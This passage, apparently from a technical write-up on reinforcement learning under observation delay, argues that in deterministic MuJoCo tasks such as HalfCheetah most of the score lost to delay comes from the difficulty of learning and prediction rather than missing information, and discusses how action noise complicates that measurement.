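MuJoCo's transitions are deterministic, so the last observed state and the actions taken since then determine the current state exactly. After the first few steps of an episode, a perfect learner with this information would do as well as one without delay. On HalfCheetah at a delay of 20, the best method in Lee and colleagues' tests scored less than half as much as SAC without delay. Missing information can explain only the part of that gap from the start of each episode, so most of it must come from the difficulty of learning and predicting.

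Random noise in the actions makes some of the lost information unrecoverable, but it would also lower the score of an agent without delay. The drop in score in the noise tests above combines both effects. Measuring the loss from stale information alone would require comparing the best policies with and without delay in the same noisy world. One can compute both policies in a world as small as the two-sided one, but not for a simulated robot with a continuous range of states.
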